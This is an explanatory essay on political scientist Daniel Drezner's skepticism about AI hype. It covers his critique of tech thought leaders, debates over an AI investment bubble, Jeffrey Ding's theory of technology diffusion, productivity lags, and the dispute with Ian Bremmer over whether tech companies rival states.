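# Daniel Drezner's skepticism about AI hype

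## Who is Daniel Drezner, and why does he distrust technologists' predictions?

Daniel W. Drezner is an American political scientist and a professor of international politics at Tufts University's Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy. Most of his scholarship concerns economic sanctions, the world economy and the use of power between states. Since 2022 he has also written a newsletter, *Drezner's World*, where he occasionally discusses artificial intelligence, usually to question someone else's big claim. "AI hype" commonly means claims about AI that are more confident or sweeping than the evidence supports.

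Drezner received his doctorate from Stanford in 1996 and then taught at the University of Colorado and the University of Chicago, according to a curriculum vitae at Brookings, the Washington think tank where he was a fellow. He started a blog in September 2002, while he was an untenured assistant professor. In *Happy Anniversary To Me!*, a 2026 newsletter marking his twenty years at Fletcher, Drezner recalls that people at Chicago thought it disreputable for a junior scholar to publish anything outside academic venues. The university denied him tenure in 2005, and he moved to Fletcher the next year. He took the blog to the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 2009 and to the *Washington Post* in 2014, where he wrote the column "Spoiler Alerts".

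Drezner gave up the column in 2022 because the pace had worn him out and he had a book to write. He moved to the newsletter platform Substack, and in his first post there, *Greetings and Salutations*, he explained that he planned to write shorter, quicker pieces without an editor. He would keep the platform for ideas whose timing mattered as much as their content. Most of his remarks on AI come from these posts, and they are quick reactions to the news rather than parts of a worked-out theory.

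On July 1, 2025, Drezner became Fletcher's academic dean, a post below dean that oversees the faculty and the curriculum. Administrators often say less in public once they take such a job, for fear that people will mistake their opinions for the school's. In *What My New Job Means For Drezner's World*, he said that he would continue the newsletter as before and that nothing in it represents the views of Fletcher or Tufts.

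Drezner writes about AI only occasionally. The Fletcher School's profile *Daniel Drezner* lists his research areas as economic statecraft, American grand strategy, global political economy and power in world politics. In a run of six posts on *Drezner's World* in December 2025, no headline mentions AI, and most concern Donald Trump and American policy towards Europe. On the newsletter's "about" page, Drezner sorts his knowledge into three rings. He places "tech trends" in the outermost, where he is a "very interested amateur". The innermost ring, for subjects on which he calls himself an expert, includes the marketplace of foreign policy ideas. His best arguments about AI draw on this expertise and concern the people who make claims about the technology.

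### Thought leaders and their patrons

Those arguments go back to his 2017 book *The Ideas Industry*, published five years before ChatGPT. Drezner uses "the marketplace of ideas" to mean the opinions and intellectual work on offer and how far policymakers and the public embrace them. He thinks this marketplace has grown larger, louder and more lucrative, and has become an industry with a circuit of conferences and panels where intellectuals mix with the political and business elite.

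The book's central distinction is between public intellectuals and thought leaders. Public intellectuals have enough training to comment on many subjects, and their main service is criticism, because they can tell when an idea is bad and explain why. Thought leaders are evangelists for a single way of explaining the world. In an interview for Tufts Now's *Pundits for Hire* (2017), Drezner compared the two to the fox, who knows a little about a lot, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing, from Isaiah Berlin's essay. He said thought leaders will fit any problem to the idea they already have.

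Drezner does not want to get rid of thought leaders. He thinks a marketplace of ideas goes stale when public intellectuals dominate it, because they keep new ideas out. When thought leaders dominate, many new ideas get in, but the stupid ones survive because nobody has the standing to discredit them. Drezner thinks the United States has moved a long way toward domination by thought leaders, for three reasons. Public trust in authority has fallen for half a century, so critics can no longer rely on their credentials to dismiss an idea. Political polarization has created separate audiences, each happy to support thinkers who tell it what it wants to hear. The rich have also become much richer.

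He considers the last of these the most important. A century ago American plutocrats put their money into universities, think tanks and foundations. Today's plutocrats set up their own salons and publishing platforms and take a close interest in what they produce. This can skew the debate without bribery, because wealthy people prefer to fund thinkers who already share their outlook. Some thinkers are glad to oblige, and the money then helps them ignore critics who have no such backing. If he is right, an idea's prominence is weak evidence of its quality, since it may have spread because it is good or because it appealed to someone very rich.

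Drezner wants public intellectuals to argue more with popular thought leaders, taking them one by one. He was still using the framework in August 2026, when he applied it in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI* to two writers who had used AI in their work and received very different reactions.

### What is new, and is it true?

By 2023 some patrons were publishing ideas of their own. That October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who in the 1990s had helped develop Mosaic, the first widely popular graphical web browser, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of about 5,000 words, on his investment firm's website. Many people mocked it on social media, which made Drezner a little uneasy because he thought much of it was correct.

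Drezner's *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"* contains the closest thing he has to a method for judging technologists' claims. He arrived at it through a quarrel about five years earlier with Eric Weinstein, a commentator who disliked a "Spoiler Alerts" column on the so-called Intellectual Dark Web and asked Drezner to read more of his work before labelling him a thought leader. Drezner read it and concluded that much of what Weinstein said was true but already known, and that his new claims were false. He came to think the same of many Silicon Valley thinkers, so he considers shouting that they are wrong about everything a poor way to argue with them. He thinks it is better to pay close attention to what they say, pick out what is new, and ask whether it is true.

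Drezner's worked example is the one paragraph on international relations in Andreessen's manifesto. Andreessen writes that America and its allies should be strong. He argues that liberal democracies get their strength from their economies, culture and armed forces, all of which draw on technology, and that democracies that fall behind in technology lose to autocratic rivals. Drezner says this is definitely true but not new, since some version of the paragraph has appeared in every essay on America's future in *Foreign Affairs*, the establishment journal of American foreign policy, for a century. He gives the same verdict on Andreessen's line that technology is a lever for making more with less, which is what economists mean by productivity growth. He then adds that Andreessen went on to get "a few obvious things wrong".

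Drezner's verdict on the international relations paragraph is perhaps generous. Most people accept that national power depends partly on technology, but it is much less obvious that cultural strength flows from technology, and Drezner lets that claim through. His admitted rooting interest in the United States and liberal democracy may have influenced him. Still, the exercise shows why the method is useful, because readers who agree with a manifesto's old truths, such as those about productivity growth, are more inclined to accept its bolder new claims.

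One of the bolder claims in Andreessen's text is that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI that was prevented from existing would have averted them. Two years later, in an academic essay, Drezner called this a severe calculation that leaves out a variety of systemic risks.

Drezner's last step assumes that somebody can find out whether the new claim is true, which is difficult for predictions about AI. A claim about the sources of national power can be checked against a century of scholarship, but there is no comparable scholarship yet on what AI will do by 2035. Readers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as existing trends, the forecaster's record, and how similar predictions have turned out. They can also ask what sort of person is making the forecast and how that person came to believe it, which is the question Drezner pursued next.

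### How winning misleads

Drezner's academic essay, "The winner's intellectual curse", appeared in December 2025 in the *Review of International Studies*, in a forum on technology billionaires that Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) titled *Oligarchic sovereignty*. The essay's title plays on the "winner's curse" of auction theory, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated what the prize is worth.

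Drezner thinks the technologists he criticizes are sincere but too sure of themselves. Political economists usually assume that people's policy views follow from their material interests, which would suggest that technologists say whatever makes them money. Drezner thinks this misses that Silicon Valley's leading figures are interested in ideas and want others to take them seriously as thinkers. They write manifestos, give private lectures and fill conferences about big ideas.

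The trouble starts when a founder who succeeded by disrupting an industry wrongly concludes that the same approach will work on politics and philosophy. Political conflict then looks to the founder like faulty code that needs hacking, when it is often a lasting clash between people who want different things. In an ordinary career, other people would challenge this idea, but very rich people hear less criticism. Drezner told Tufts Now in 2017 that speaking truth to money is harder than speaking truth to power. In his 2025 essay, he called it "next to impossible".

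Drezner's main evidence is a set of group chats that Andreessen organized among technologists. One chat brought in liberal intellectuals who had signed a 2020 open letter in *Harper's* magazine to argue with more conservative technologists. It did not last long, and some of the liberals were surprised at how little the technologists cared about free speech compared with power. Drezner also quotes a participant who was amazed at how much a small group of people talking to each other had shaped conclusions that outsiders thought everyone had reached independently. He sees a sign of where this leads in the popularity among technologists of Curtis Yarvin, a former programmer who wants to turn the United States into an autocracy run like a start-up.

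This evidence is only suggestive. The account of the chats comes from a single news article, and Drezner doesn't compare technologists with other elites. Bankers, generals and professors of international relations may be just as prone to groupthink. He also treats effective altruism (a movement to do the most good by calculation) and effective accelerationism (which wants technology to advance as fast as possible) as variants of one rationalist outlook. The two camps have fought bitterly over AI, though both believe it will be enormously powerful. Drezner's case would be tighter if he had aimed it at that shared belief.

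In the other half of the essay, Drezner argues that technologists want authority over the long-term future because they believe they alone can see far enough ahead to save humanity from extinction. He finds this odd in people who run companies. None of the ten largest corporations by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one from the 2000 list was. Among the countries with the largest economies, 80% of the 1980 list and all of the 2000 list were still there in 2025. The comparison is a bit rough, since a company can drop out of the top ten and carry on for decades, but it suggests that states have a better claim to a long view.

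His argument, though, depends on what technologists believe. Several of them, including Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel and OpenAI's Sam Altman, have put money into extending the human lifespan. Drezner used this theme to introduce the essay to his newsletter readers. In *On Monsters, Men, and Time Horizons* (Drezner, 2025), he described watching Guillermo del Toro's film of *Frankenstein* and finding Victor Frankenstein hard to like. He wrote that the easy parallel is between the creature and generative AI, but the parallel between technologists and Frankenstein, who also wants to end death, struck him as deeper.

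Technology fortunes have helped fund several institutes that study existential risks, meaning threats that could end humanity. According to Drezner, these institutes tend to count the welfare of future people equally with that of people alive now, an approach called longtermism. Suppose a trillion people are still to be born. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction then counts as much as a billion deaths, or a thousand times more than a disaster certain to kill a million people today. By this reasoning, a rogue AI ranks above climate change as a danger, even if a climate disaster is much more likely.

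Drezner objects that the same habit of mind lets technologists "brush off short-term concerns" about the harm their products do by pointing to later benefits. People can already document the harm, but nobody can show that benefits promised decades from now will fail to arrive, and the person who promised them faces no consequences in the meantime. I think this is the most useful idea in the essay, and it applies to much AI marketing. It works less well against those who worry about extinction, because many of them want AI companies to slow down and so aren't brushing off concerns. Not all of them would accept Drezner's description of the danger as low-probability either, and he offers no estimate of his own.

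### When interested parties are right

A technologist's commercial interest in AI is a reason to check their forecasts against independent evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular forecast is false.

Some critics draw a stronger conclusion from this point than it supports. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. A bad record is a fair reason for doubt, but to show that insiders are less reliable than outsiders, one would have to compare their records on the same questions.

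The outsiders did badly on at least one such question. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which "superforecasters", people with a proven record of successful prediction, gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would score well enough for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. These forecasters had no AI product to promote, yet they were far too cautious. This one miss doesn't discredit their method, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes occur.

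Williams, writing about AI skeptics in general, asks them to take seriously the view that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that systems far more capable than any human will quickly follow, and that they will transform the world soon afterwards. He points out that its proponents include pioneers of the field and forecasters with impressive records, as well as company executives. He would not dismiss the executives either, because they have built a huge industry on a technology that demonstrably works. He also cites measurements, open to anyone to examine, that the length of software tasks leading systems complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three to four months since 2024.

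Drezner's essay does suggest a partial reply. People with no stake in an AI company may still not have reached their views independently. Williams says that the view has taken hold among people who work on AI and AI safety and in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and some of the fortunes Drezner writes about have funded research in those circles. If these people all read one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the view on their own. That would be a reason to give their testimony less weight, but it would not affect the measurements.

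Drezner also has interests of his own. He is a tenured critic who argues that society needs its critics more than ever, and, as Tufts Now noted in 2017, he is a busy participant in the industry he describes. By his own reasoning, these interests are a reason to check his claims but not to dismiss them.

Drezner's 2023 test holds up better than his sociological argument because it directs the reader to the claim itself. Applied to the view Williams describes, the test separates what is already widely accepted from what is new. Many skeptics, including Williams, now accept that AI is improving fast and will matter a great deal. The new part is the speed and scale of the predicted change. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, while the boldest forecasters expect AI to take only a few years. Williams doubts this forecast but concedes that he knows of no decisive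 argument against it.

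## What does he say about the AI boom and its effect on the economy?

The speed of change matters a great deal to investors, who have put huge sums into AI hoping it will pay off soon. In *Three Readings About Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post published between mid-October and November 21, 2025, Drezner recommends a newspaper column about AI investment, a book about technology and national power, and an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell on AI as a means of governing.

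Drezner asks whether the surge of investment in AI is creating a bubble, in which prices rise far above what the assets will ever earn. He quotes the economist Brad DeLong, who thought that without "sky-high optimism about AI" the American economy would probably be in recession. Drezner notes that companies were paying for more and more of their AI investment with debt.

Drezner says that bubbles begin with a real change in the value of some asset and cause trouble once investors overreact to it, though he doesn't say that AI is a bubble. On this view, a crash in AI shares would show that investors had paid too much, but the technology could still be very valuable, as the internet was after the dot-com crash of 2000. His claim doesn't help us judge whether today's prices are too high, because it holds whether AI is worth a lot or only a little.

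### Cargo cults and circular money

Drezner takes his evidence that prices might be too high, including the figures and historical comparisons, from Gillian Tett's *Financial Times* column *AI has a cargo cult problem* (2025). In the passage he quotes, Tett reports that ten loss-making start-ups, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, had a combined valuation of close to $1 trillion. Venture capitalists had put $161 billion into AI that year. The consultancy Bain estimated that the technology companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by 2030 to fund their data centers.

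UnHerd's *Who will survive the AI crash* put total AI revenue in 2025 at only $60 billion, compared with about $400 billion spent on data centers. If Bain's figure refers to a single year, AI revenue would have to double every year for five years to reach it.

Tett's title refers to islanders in Melanesia who, after the Second World War, built imitation airstrips and aircraft in the hope that cargo planes would return. The physicist Richard Feynman borrowed the image for research that copies the form of science but gets no results. Tett applies it to companies that build enormous data centers because everyone else is building them. She also compares the boom to the years before 2008. AI companies and their suppliers had begun to finance one another, in deals that linked OpenAI with Nvidia, Oracle, AMD and Broadcom. This circular financing reminded Tett of the credit derivatives that once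 tied banks to insurers and hid how much risk was concentrated in a few places.

The first comparison suggests that AI may fail to deliver, since the cargo planes never came. The second is about how losses spread, and it could apply even if AI delivers everything its makers promise, but too late to repay the debt. Drezner's view of bubbles fits the second much better, because he points out that Tett herself does not think AI is worthless.

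Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, listed the IMF, the Bank of England and several large banks among the many others who were also worried at the time, warning that valuations were reaching levels last seen before the dot-com crash. Technology investors replied that this was a "good" industrial bubble, which would leave useful equipment behind, rather than a speculative one, but Thornhill thought it was probably both.

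Railways are the usual example of a good bubble, but their record is mixed. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) consulted two people who have studied the railway manias of nineteenth-century Britain. Andrew Odlyzko told him that investors in the 1830s mania eventually did well if they held on, but Harford adds that one can't say the same of the 1840s or the 1860s. William Quinn took comfort from the 1840s, when banks stayed out of the bubble and its bursting did limited damage. Odlyzko was unimpressed by comparisons with AI, because people at least understood what a railway was supposed to do. Railway lines also last for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a crash in AI would probably leave less behind.

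### Why the spread of a technology matters more than its invention

Drezner also keeps AI's underlying value in mind because, if AI is as important as many strategists believe, the country that uses it best may come to lead the world economy. Here he draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) was the subject of a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) contributed to the roundtable, titled *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Ding replied.

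Ding thinks most of the gain from a general-purpose technology such as electricity comes from ordinary firms that adopt it, wherever its inventor lived, because it can raise output in almost every industry. Ding therefore disagrees with most scholars of rising and declining powers, who have concentrated on "leading sectors", the newest and fastest-growing industries of an era. They argue that a country that dominates these industries has a near-monopoly, and that the profits let it overtake its rivals.

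Ordinary firms can't adopt a new technology without people who know how to adapt it to their needs. Ding therefore puts most weight on educating and training many engineers in the relevant skills. A country that does this well spreads the technology sooner, which raises productivity across its whole economy. Over several decades, that country may overtake a rival that had better inventors.

Ding supports this with history. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanical and civil engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs, and because workers could attend evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories.

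Japan is the best test because the two theories predict different outcomes there. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's. A leading-sector theorist would have expected Japan to take the lead. It never did, and Ding argues that this was because computers spread faster and further through the American economy. David Kang, another reviewer, isn't convinced that this was the main reason. Japan had a much smaller population than the United States, and its governments put off economic reform for decades, so it might have fallen short anyway.

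The gains come late because firms have to reorganize before they benefit much from a new technology. Many early electric factories simply replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept everything else where it was. Productivity rose a lot only after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work, which took decades. Drezner finds Ding persuasive on this point. He mentions the economist Zvi Griliches, known for a 1957 study of hybrid corn, who argued that a technology can take a generation to reach its best use even within one sector.

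### What can a government do with a theory like this?

Drezner complains that policymakers can't do much with Ding's theory. If it's right, a shift in world power begins decades before anyone can see it. Politicians have little reason to work on something that far off, and even an excellent foreign policy will fail if another country puts the new technology to use faster.

He also objects that Ding can recognize a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. AI might be one, but green technology might spread more widely, and it would probably need different skills and institutions. Drezner reports in his newsletter that strategists widely regard AI as the most significant general-purpose technology in decades. He is more careful in the review, where he says that Ding's argument about the present depends on whether AI is a general-purpose technology at all.

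The spread of a technology creates winners and losers, and the losers may fight it. Drezner's last objection, which gave the review its title, "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions", is that Ding says little about these fights. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, give the example of the Trump administration's efforts to block renewable energy.

Ding concedes that the politics needs more study. He suggests that one difficulty is that the benefits of diffusion are scattered among many people, while help for a leading sector goes to a few firms that know exactly what they stand to gain. He is less willing to accept that the theory has no use. Researchers can estimate how general a technology is before its full effects arrive, for example by counting how many classes of patent use its vocabulary. Governments can also use the theory to see what to avoid. Ding thinks American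 officials are fixated on stopping inventions from leaking to China, when they would do better to keep admitting the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers. He quotes *Mad Men* ("That's what the money is for!") to make the point that acting on any of this is the politicians' job.

Ding's argument about usefulness is stronger than Drezner's. Training more engineers and admitting them from abroad are sensible policies even for a government that can't tell when the benefits will arrive. Drezner still makes a good point about incentives, but it explains why governments might neglect the theory, and Ding can't really be blamed for that.

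It is also hard to reconcile with his argument for long-lived states in his essay on technology billionaires. A state can last for centuries under governments that never plan beyond the next election, so its age is poor evidence of foresight.

Ding's emphasis on use had won some support by 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026), the writer Sebastian Mallaby said that the race with China may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on who puts AI to use across the economy. Ding's forecast that the United States was better placed than China to do this, which Drezner singled out for praise, looks less secure. In an episode a month later titled *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, Mallaby and the economist Rebecca Patterson questioned whether American success was inevitable.

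### How long did computers take?

In both the post and the review, Drezner illustrates the lag with a remark by the economist Robert Solow: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Drezner says Solow made the remark just before the boom of the 1990s, when the effects of computers showed up in the figures.

Solow made the remark in the *New York Times Book Review* on July 12, 1987. American output per hour of work had been growing at about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. Growth sped up in about 1995, to 2.5% a year or a little more for the rest of the decade. That was about eight years after Solow's remark, which is somewhat long to call "just before." An increase from 1.5% to 2.5% a year cuts the time output per hour takes to double from about 47 years to 28.

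But computers had been around for years by 1987, so the length of the lag depends on when one starts counting. AI's lag could likewise be counted from 2012, when a neural network won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table shows when an AI productivity boom would begin if AI took as long as computers did.

| Starting point for computers | Years until 1995 | Boom begins, counting AI from 2012 | Boom begins, counting AI from 2022 |
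|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial computers, 1951 | 44 | 2056 | 2066 |
| First microprocessor, 1971 | 24 | 2036 | 2046 |
| IBM personal computer, 1981 | 14 | 2026 | 2036 |

The answers run from 2026 to 2066, so the analogy fits both a boom that has already begun and one that is decades away. It would be fairer to count from when people could say of AI what Solow said of computers. If that was 2026, an eight-year gap would put the boom in 2034. Vinh Nguyen, an AI specialist quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Boom or Bubble?*, gave a similar estimate in November 2026, saying that growth from the spread of AI would take another five to eight years.

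AI might also spread faster than computers did. It runs on machines and networks that most firms already own, and it can do some of the work of adoption itself, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records. In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it could drive its own diffusion. Drezner doesn't consider this possibility, though it is the best reason to doubt that the history of electricity and computers is much of a guide to AI.

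### The boom a year later

Productivity growth in late 2026 is respectable, but it doesn't yet look like that of the late 1990s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* records an increase of 2.1% over the full year to that quarter. The other three quarters must therefore have averaged about 1.6%, close to the rate that puzzled Solow. Manufacturing productivity grew only 0.3% in the third quarter. The figures also don't show how much of any increase came from AI.

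The Council on Foreign Relations cites conflicting studies of particular industries. Some found faster productivity growth in skilled services that use a lot of AI, such as software and finance, while others found no measurable growth in industries that had adopted it. In his review of Ding, Drezner wrote that the value added by spreading AI remained unclear. A year later, that was still a fair description of the economic data, even though the technology had improved enormously.

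Investors committed their money before the data came in. The five largest American cloud companies expected to spend at least $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, almost twice as much as in 2025, and had yet to see meaningful returns. Investors were getting nervous, and AI shares fell sharply in November. Slow productivity growth doesn't have to ruin these companies, since a supplier can make money long before its customers become more productive. IBM, for example, was very profitable for decades before 1995. But AI companies have to find enough paying customers before their debts fall due, and Bain's date of 2030 is earlier than most of the dates in the table.

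DeLong's warning about a recession is harder to test. American companies import much of their AI equipment, and imports don't count towards GDP. If data center construction stopped, imports would fall too, so the American economy would lose less than the full $800 billion. A fall in share prices may be the greater danger. American stock portfolios have roughly doubled since 2022, which has encouraged households to spend, and a crash would have the opposite effect.

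Drezner's worry about debt has held up best. In Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), Paul Hannon reports the Bank of England's estimate that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), dated November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concludes that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. Tett made a very similar point thirteen months earlier.

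The Bank credited AI investment with supporting global growth and did not predict a crash. It found that the year's market swings had so far done little damage beyond the markets where they began. Quinn's rule about banks is also somewhat reassuring, since losses on bonds fall first on whoever holds them, often pension funds and insurers. But the financing is so opaque that it is difficult to know how much of the risk would return to the banks.

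## Does he think technology companies and AI will change war and world order?

Drezner thinks technological change is one of the obvious ways power in world politics can shift. But he doesn't think power has shifted from states to technology companies.

Drezner (2019) set out his general view in *Technological change and international relations*, several years before ChatGPT. He argues that technology changes world politics, but world politics also affects how fast technology advances. His main cases are nuclear weapons and the Internet, and the early history of both fits this claim. The United States began its nuclear weapons project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and it had a working weapon by 1945. During the Cold War, the Pentagon paid for ARPANET, the computer network from which the Internet grew.

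Drezner also argues that every new technology redistributes wealth and disrupts society. It creates winners and losers, changes what people and governments want, and gives them a chance to build new norms and organizations. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and prohibits every other member from acquiring them. His later complaint that Ding's theory of diffusion leaves out politics follows from this view.

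Drezner says a technology's effects on world politics depend on what the technology is like and how much governments drive its development. A bomb program needs enormous plants to enrich uranium or make plutonium, and few buyers other than governments would pay for them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no company does. The Internet also began with government money, but it was cheap to join, and private firms built most of it after the American government opened it to business in the 1990s. Governments now depend on some of the services those firms run.

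AI shares features with both. Like the bomb, the most capable systems cost so much to develop that few organizations can make them, but those organizations are companies. This has revived an argument that Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, first made about an older generation of technology.

### "Technopolarity"

In a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Technopolar Moment", Bremmer wrote that states had been the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years and that a handful of technology companies were beginning to rival them. In his leading example, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts after the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, without any government telling them to. He concluded that it was time to think of the biggest technology companies as similar to states.

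Elon Musk seemed to prove Bremmer right in the autumn of 2022. Musk bought Twitter, gave his opinions on Ukraine and Taiwan, and threatened to cut off Ukrainians' access to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX. The *Washington Post* columnist Greg Sargent wrote that "experts" called this technopolarity. Drezner followed the link and found that the expert was Bremmer.

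Drezner replied within days in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. He wrote the post between October 27, 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, and November 9, when Meta announced the mass layoffs that Drezner says are "on the horizon". He concedes that technology can look decisive in a crisis, such as a close election or an uprising about to topple a regime, and that big technology companies have some independent effect on world politics. But he calls it "bonkers" to treat them as states whose influence is increasingly unchecked.

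Most of his evidence shows governments getting their way. China's government stepped in to prevent the sale of TikTok to an American firm, and a company insider said it would rather see TikTok die than let the United States have its algorithms. Washington had just restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, even though this hurt Apple and Intel. Drezner thinks this looks like traditional great-power politics in a new venue.

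Bremmer had divided technology companies into globalists such as Apple, nationalists such as the Chinese firm Tencent, and "techno-utopians", who look forward to a world beyond the nation-state. The techno-utopians matter most to Bremmer's case, and Drezner pointed out that they were having a terrible year. Meta's shares had collapsed. Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, which exposed the deal to a possible national security review in Washington. Drezner also suspected that Musk's remarks on Taiwan reflected a need to stay on good terms with Beijing. When European commissioner Thierry Breton reminded Musk that Twitter would have to obey the European Union's new rules on online content, Musk didn't object.

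Drezner thinks people underestimate how much businesses depend on the state. Marxists talk about the reverse, that governments need businesses to invest. Drezner also says that half a century ago the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made a case for the power of multinational corporations similar to the one now made for technology companies. Decades of research then showed that multinationals mattered but had not transformed world politics.

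The case is uneven. Meta's share price was weak evidence because it reflects expected earnings, not whether governments can control the company, and by January 2024 it had passed its old peak. Later events gave more support to the examples of state control. The TikTok dispute ended in January 2026, when a new company with mostly non-Chinese owners took over its American business under a deal that both governments had accepted. In December 2025 the European Commission fined Musk's platform, by then called X, €120 million under the rules Breton had mentioned. But the US government took X's side later that month, when it barred Breton from the country and accused him of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.

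In a later post, *It's not a multipolar world*, Drezner counted only the United States and China as great powers. He ruled out the European Union because it lacks cohesion and relies on the United States for its security, and Russia because it can't act in its own region without enormous losses. He didn't discuss companies, but none would come close to passing these tests.

### Bremmer's reply

Bremmer returned to the argument in 2025 in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. He starts with Starlink, which Drezner had mentioned only in passing. SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in 2022 and kept the country online. Months later Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so it could attack Russian ships with naval drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and even the Pentagon couldn't change his mind, according to Bremmer.

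This is Bremmer's best example, since a private citizen made a decision that would normally belong to a president or a defense minister. But Musk said in 2023 that he would have turned the service on if President Biden had ordered him to. That year the Pentagon also began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under its own contract. The episode shows that a company can make an important wartime decision when its government hasn't made one. Because Musk never received a direct order, we don't know whether he could have defied one.

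Bremmer believes AI increased the companies' lead. Only a few of them have the data, computing power and talent to build advanced systems. He says no government can move fast enough to control them, and any rules written for today's models would be out of date by the time they took effect.

But Bremmer also concedes much to Drezner. He describes how Washington banned exports of advanced chips, how China brought its technology sector under control, and how companies with close ties to the US government, such as Microsoft and Palantir, prospered while Apple and Tesla suffered. He says that AI and other new technologies can't reach full scale without state support, which is very close to Drezner's point that capital depends on the state. In 2021 Bremmer thought that technology companies might displace governments altogether. By 2025 he was describing a mixture, in which a few companies and their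 leaders have extraordinary power in the United States while the Chinese state firmly controls its own.

Bremmer adds that some technologists have stopped trying to escape the state and now want to run it. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Trump return to office in 2024 and received sweeping authority over the federal government in return. Bremmer therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether governments or companies are winning. He worries about the two combining, so that public institutions serve the goals of a small technology elite.

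Drezner's 2022 post has no good answer to this. He judged power by who prevails when a company and a government disagree, but if the company's owner helps decide what the government wants, there may be no disagreement to observe. Drezner did take technologists' political ambitions seriously in his later essay on the winner's intellectual curse. Events soon after Bremmer wrote also partly supported Drezner. Musk left the government in May 2025 and quarreled with Trump in public, and Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. Musk's authority had depended on the president's goodwill. If technologists work this hard to influence the state, they presumably think the state holds the power.

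### Which states gain?

In a 2024 review essay for *Foreign Policy*, also published by Al Majalla as *The new empires of the Internet Age*, Drezner considers which states benefit most from digital technology. He compares two books from 2023 and says both suggest technopolarity "does not have legs". He is more precise about the reason this time, arguing that states can pressure companies into compliance on "core national interests", though companies may still win when less is at stake.

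In *Underground Empire*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how American companies made money by centralizing parts of a decentralized world economy. The US government later discovered that it could use the resulting hubs to spy on its adversaries or cut them off. It can even ban other countries from exporting a product to China if the product relies on American components or technology. In *Digital Empires*, the law professor Anu Bradford puts more weight on markets. The European Union has a large market and capable regulators, so foreign companies have to follow its rules, and other governments may copy them. She counts Europe's shortage of big technology firms as an advantage, because regulators there have fewer domestic companies to please.

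Drezner gives "a slight edge" to Farrell and Newman. He isn't a neutral judge, since he had edited a book with them on the same theory, although he notes in his newsletter that his own earlier work on market power is close to Bradford's. One of his reasons concerns the EU's AI law, which Bradford expected to become a model for other countries. Drezner cites a *Politico* report that France had doubts about the European approach, American officials and Silicon Valley were pushing back hard, and those who wanted lighter rules seemed to be winning. Bradford was partly right, since South Korea passed a law in December 2024 that, like the European one, places extra duties on AI used for high-stakes purposes.

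He ends by suggesting that both theories may be right at different times. When a technology is new, the country that controls its main hubs has the advantage. As it becomes more standardized, governments elsewhere learn how to regulate it, and the size of their markets counts for more. If that is right, AI should favor the United States for now, and Europe's influence over it should grow later.

By 2026 he was more worried about how Washington would use this advantage. In *Network and Structural Power*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Drezner (2026) describes two benefits a state gains from controlling a network's hubs. It can learn what other users are doing (the "panopticon" effect) and threaten to cut them off (the "chokepoint" effect). He reports an argument from other papers in the series that AI could make many economies hugely dependent on the American technological stack, the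 chips, cloud services and software that digital products run on. Countries that stayed out would risk slower growth.

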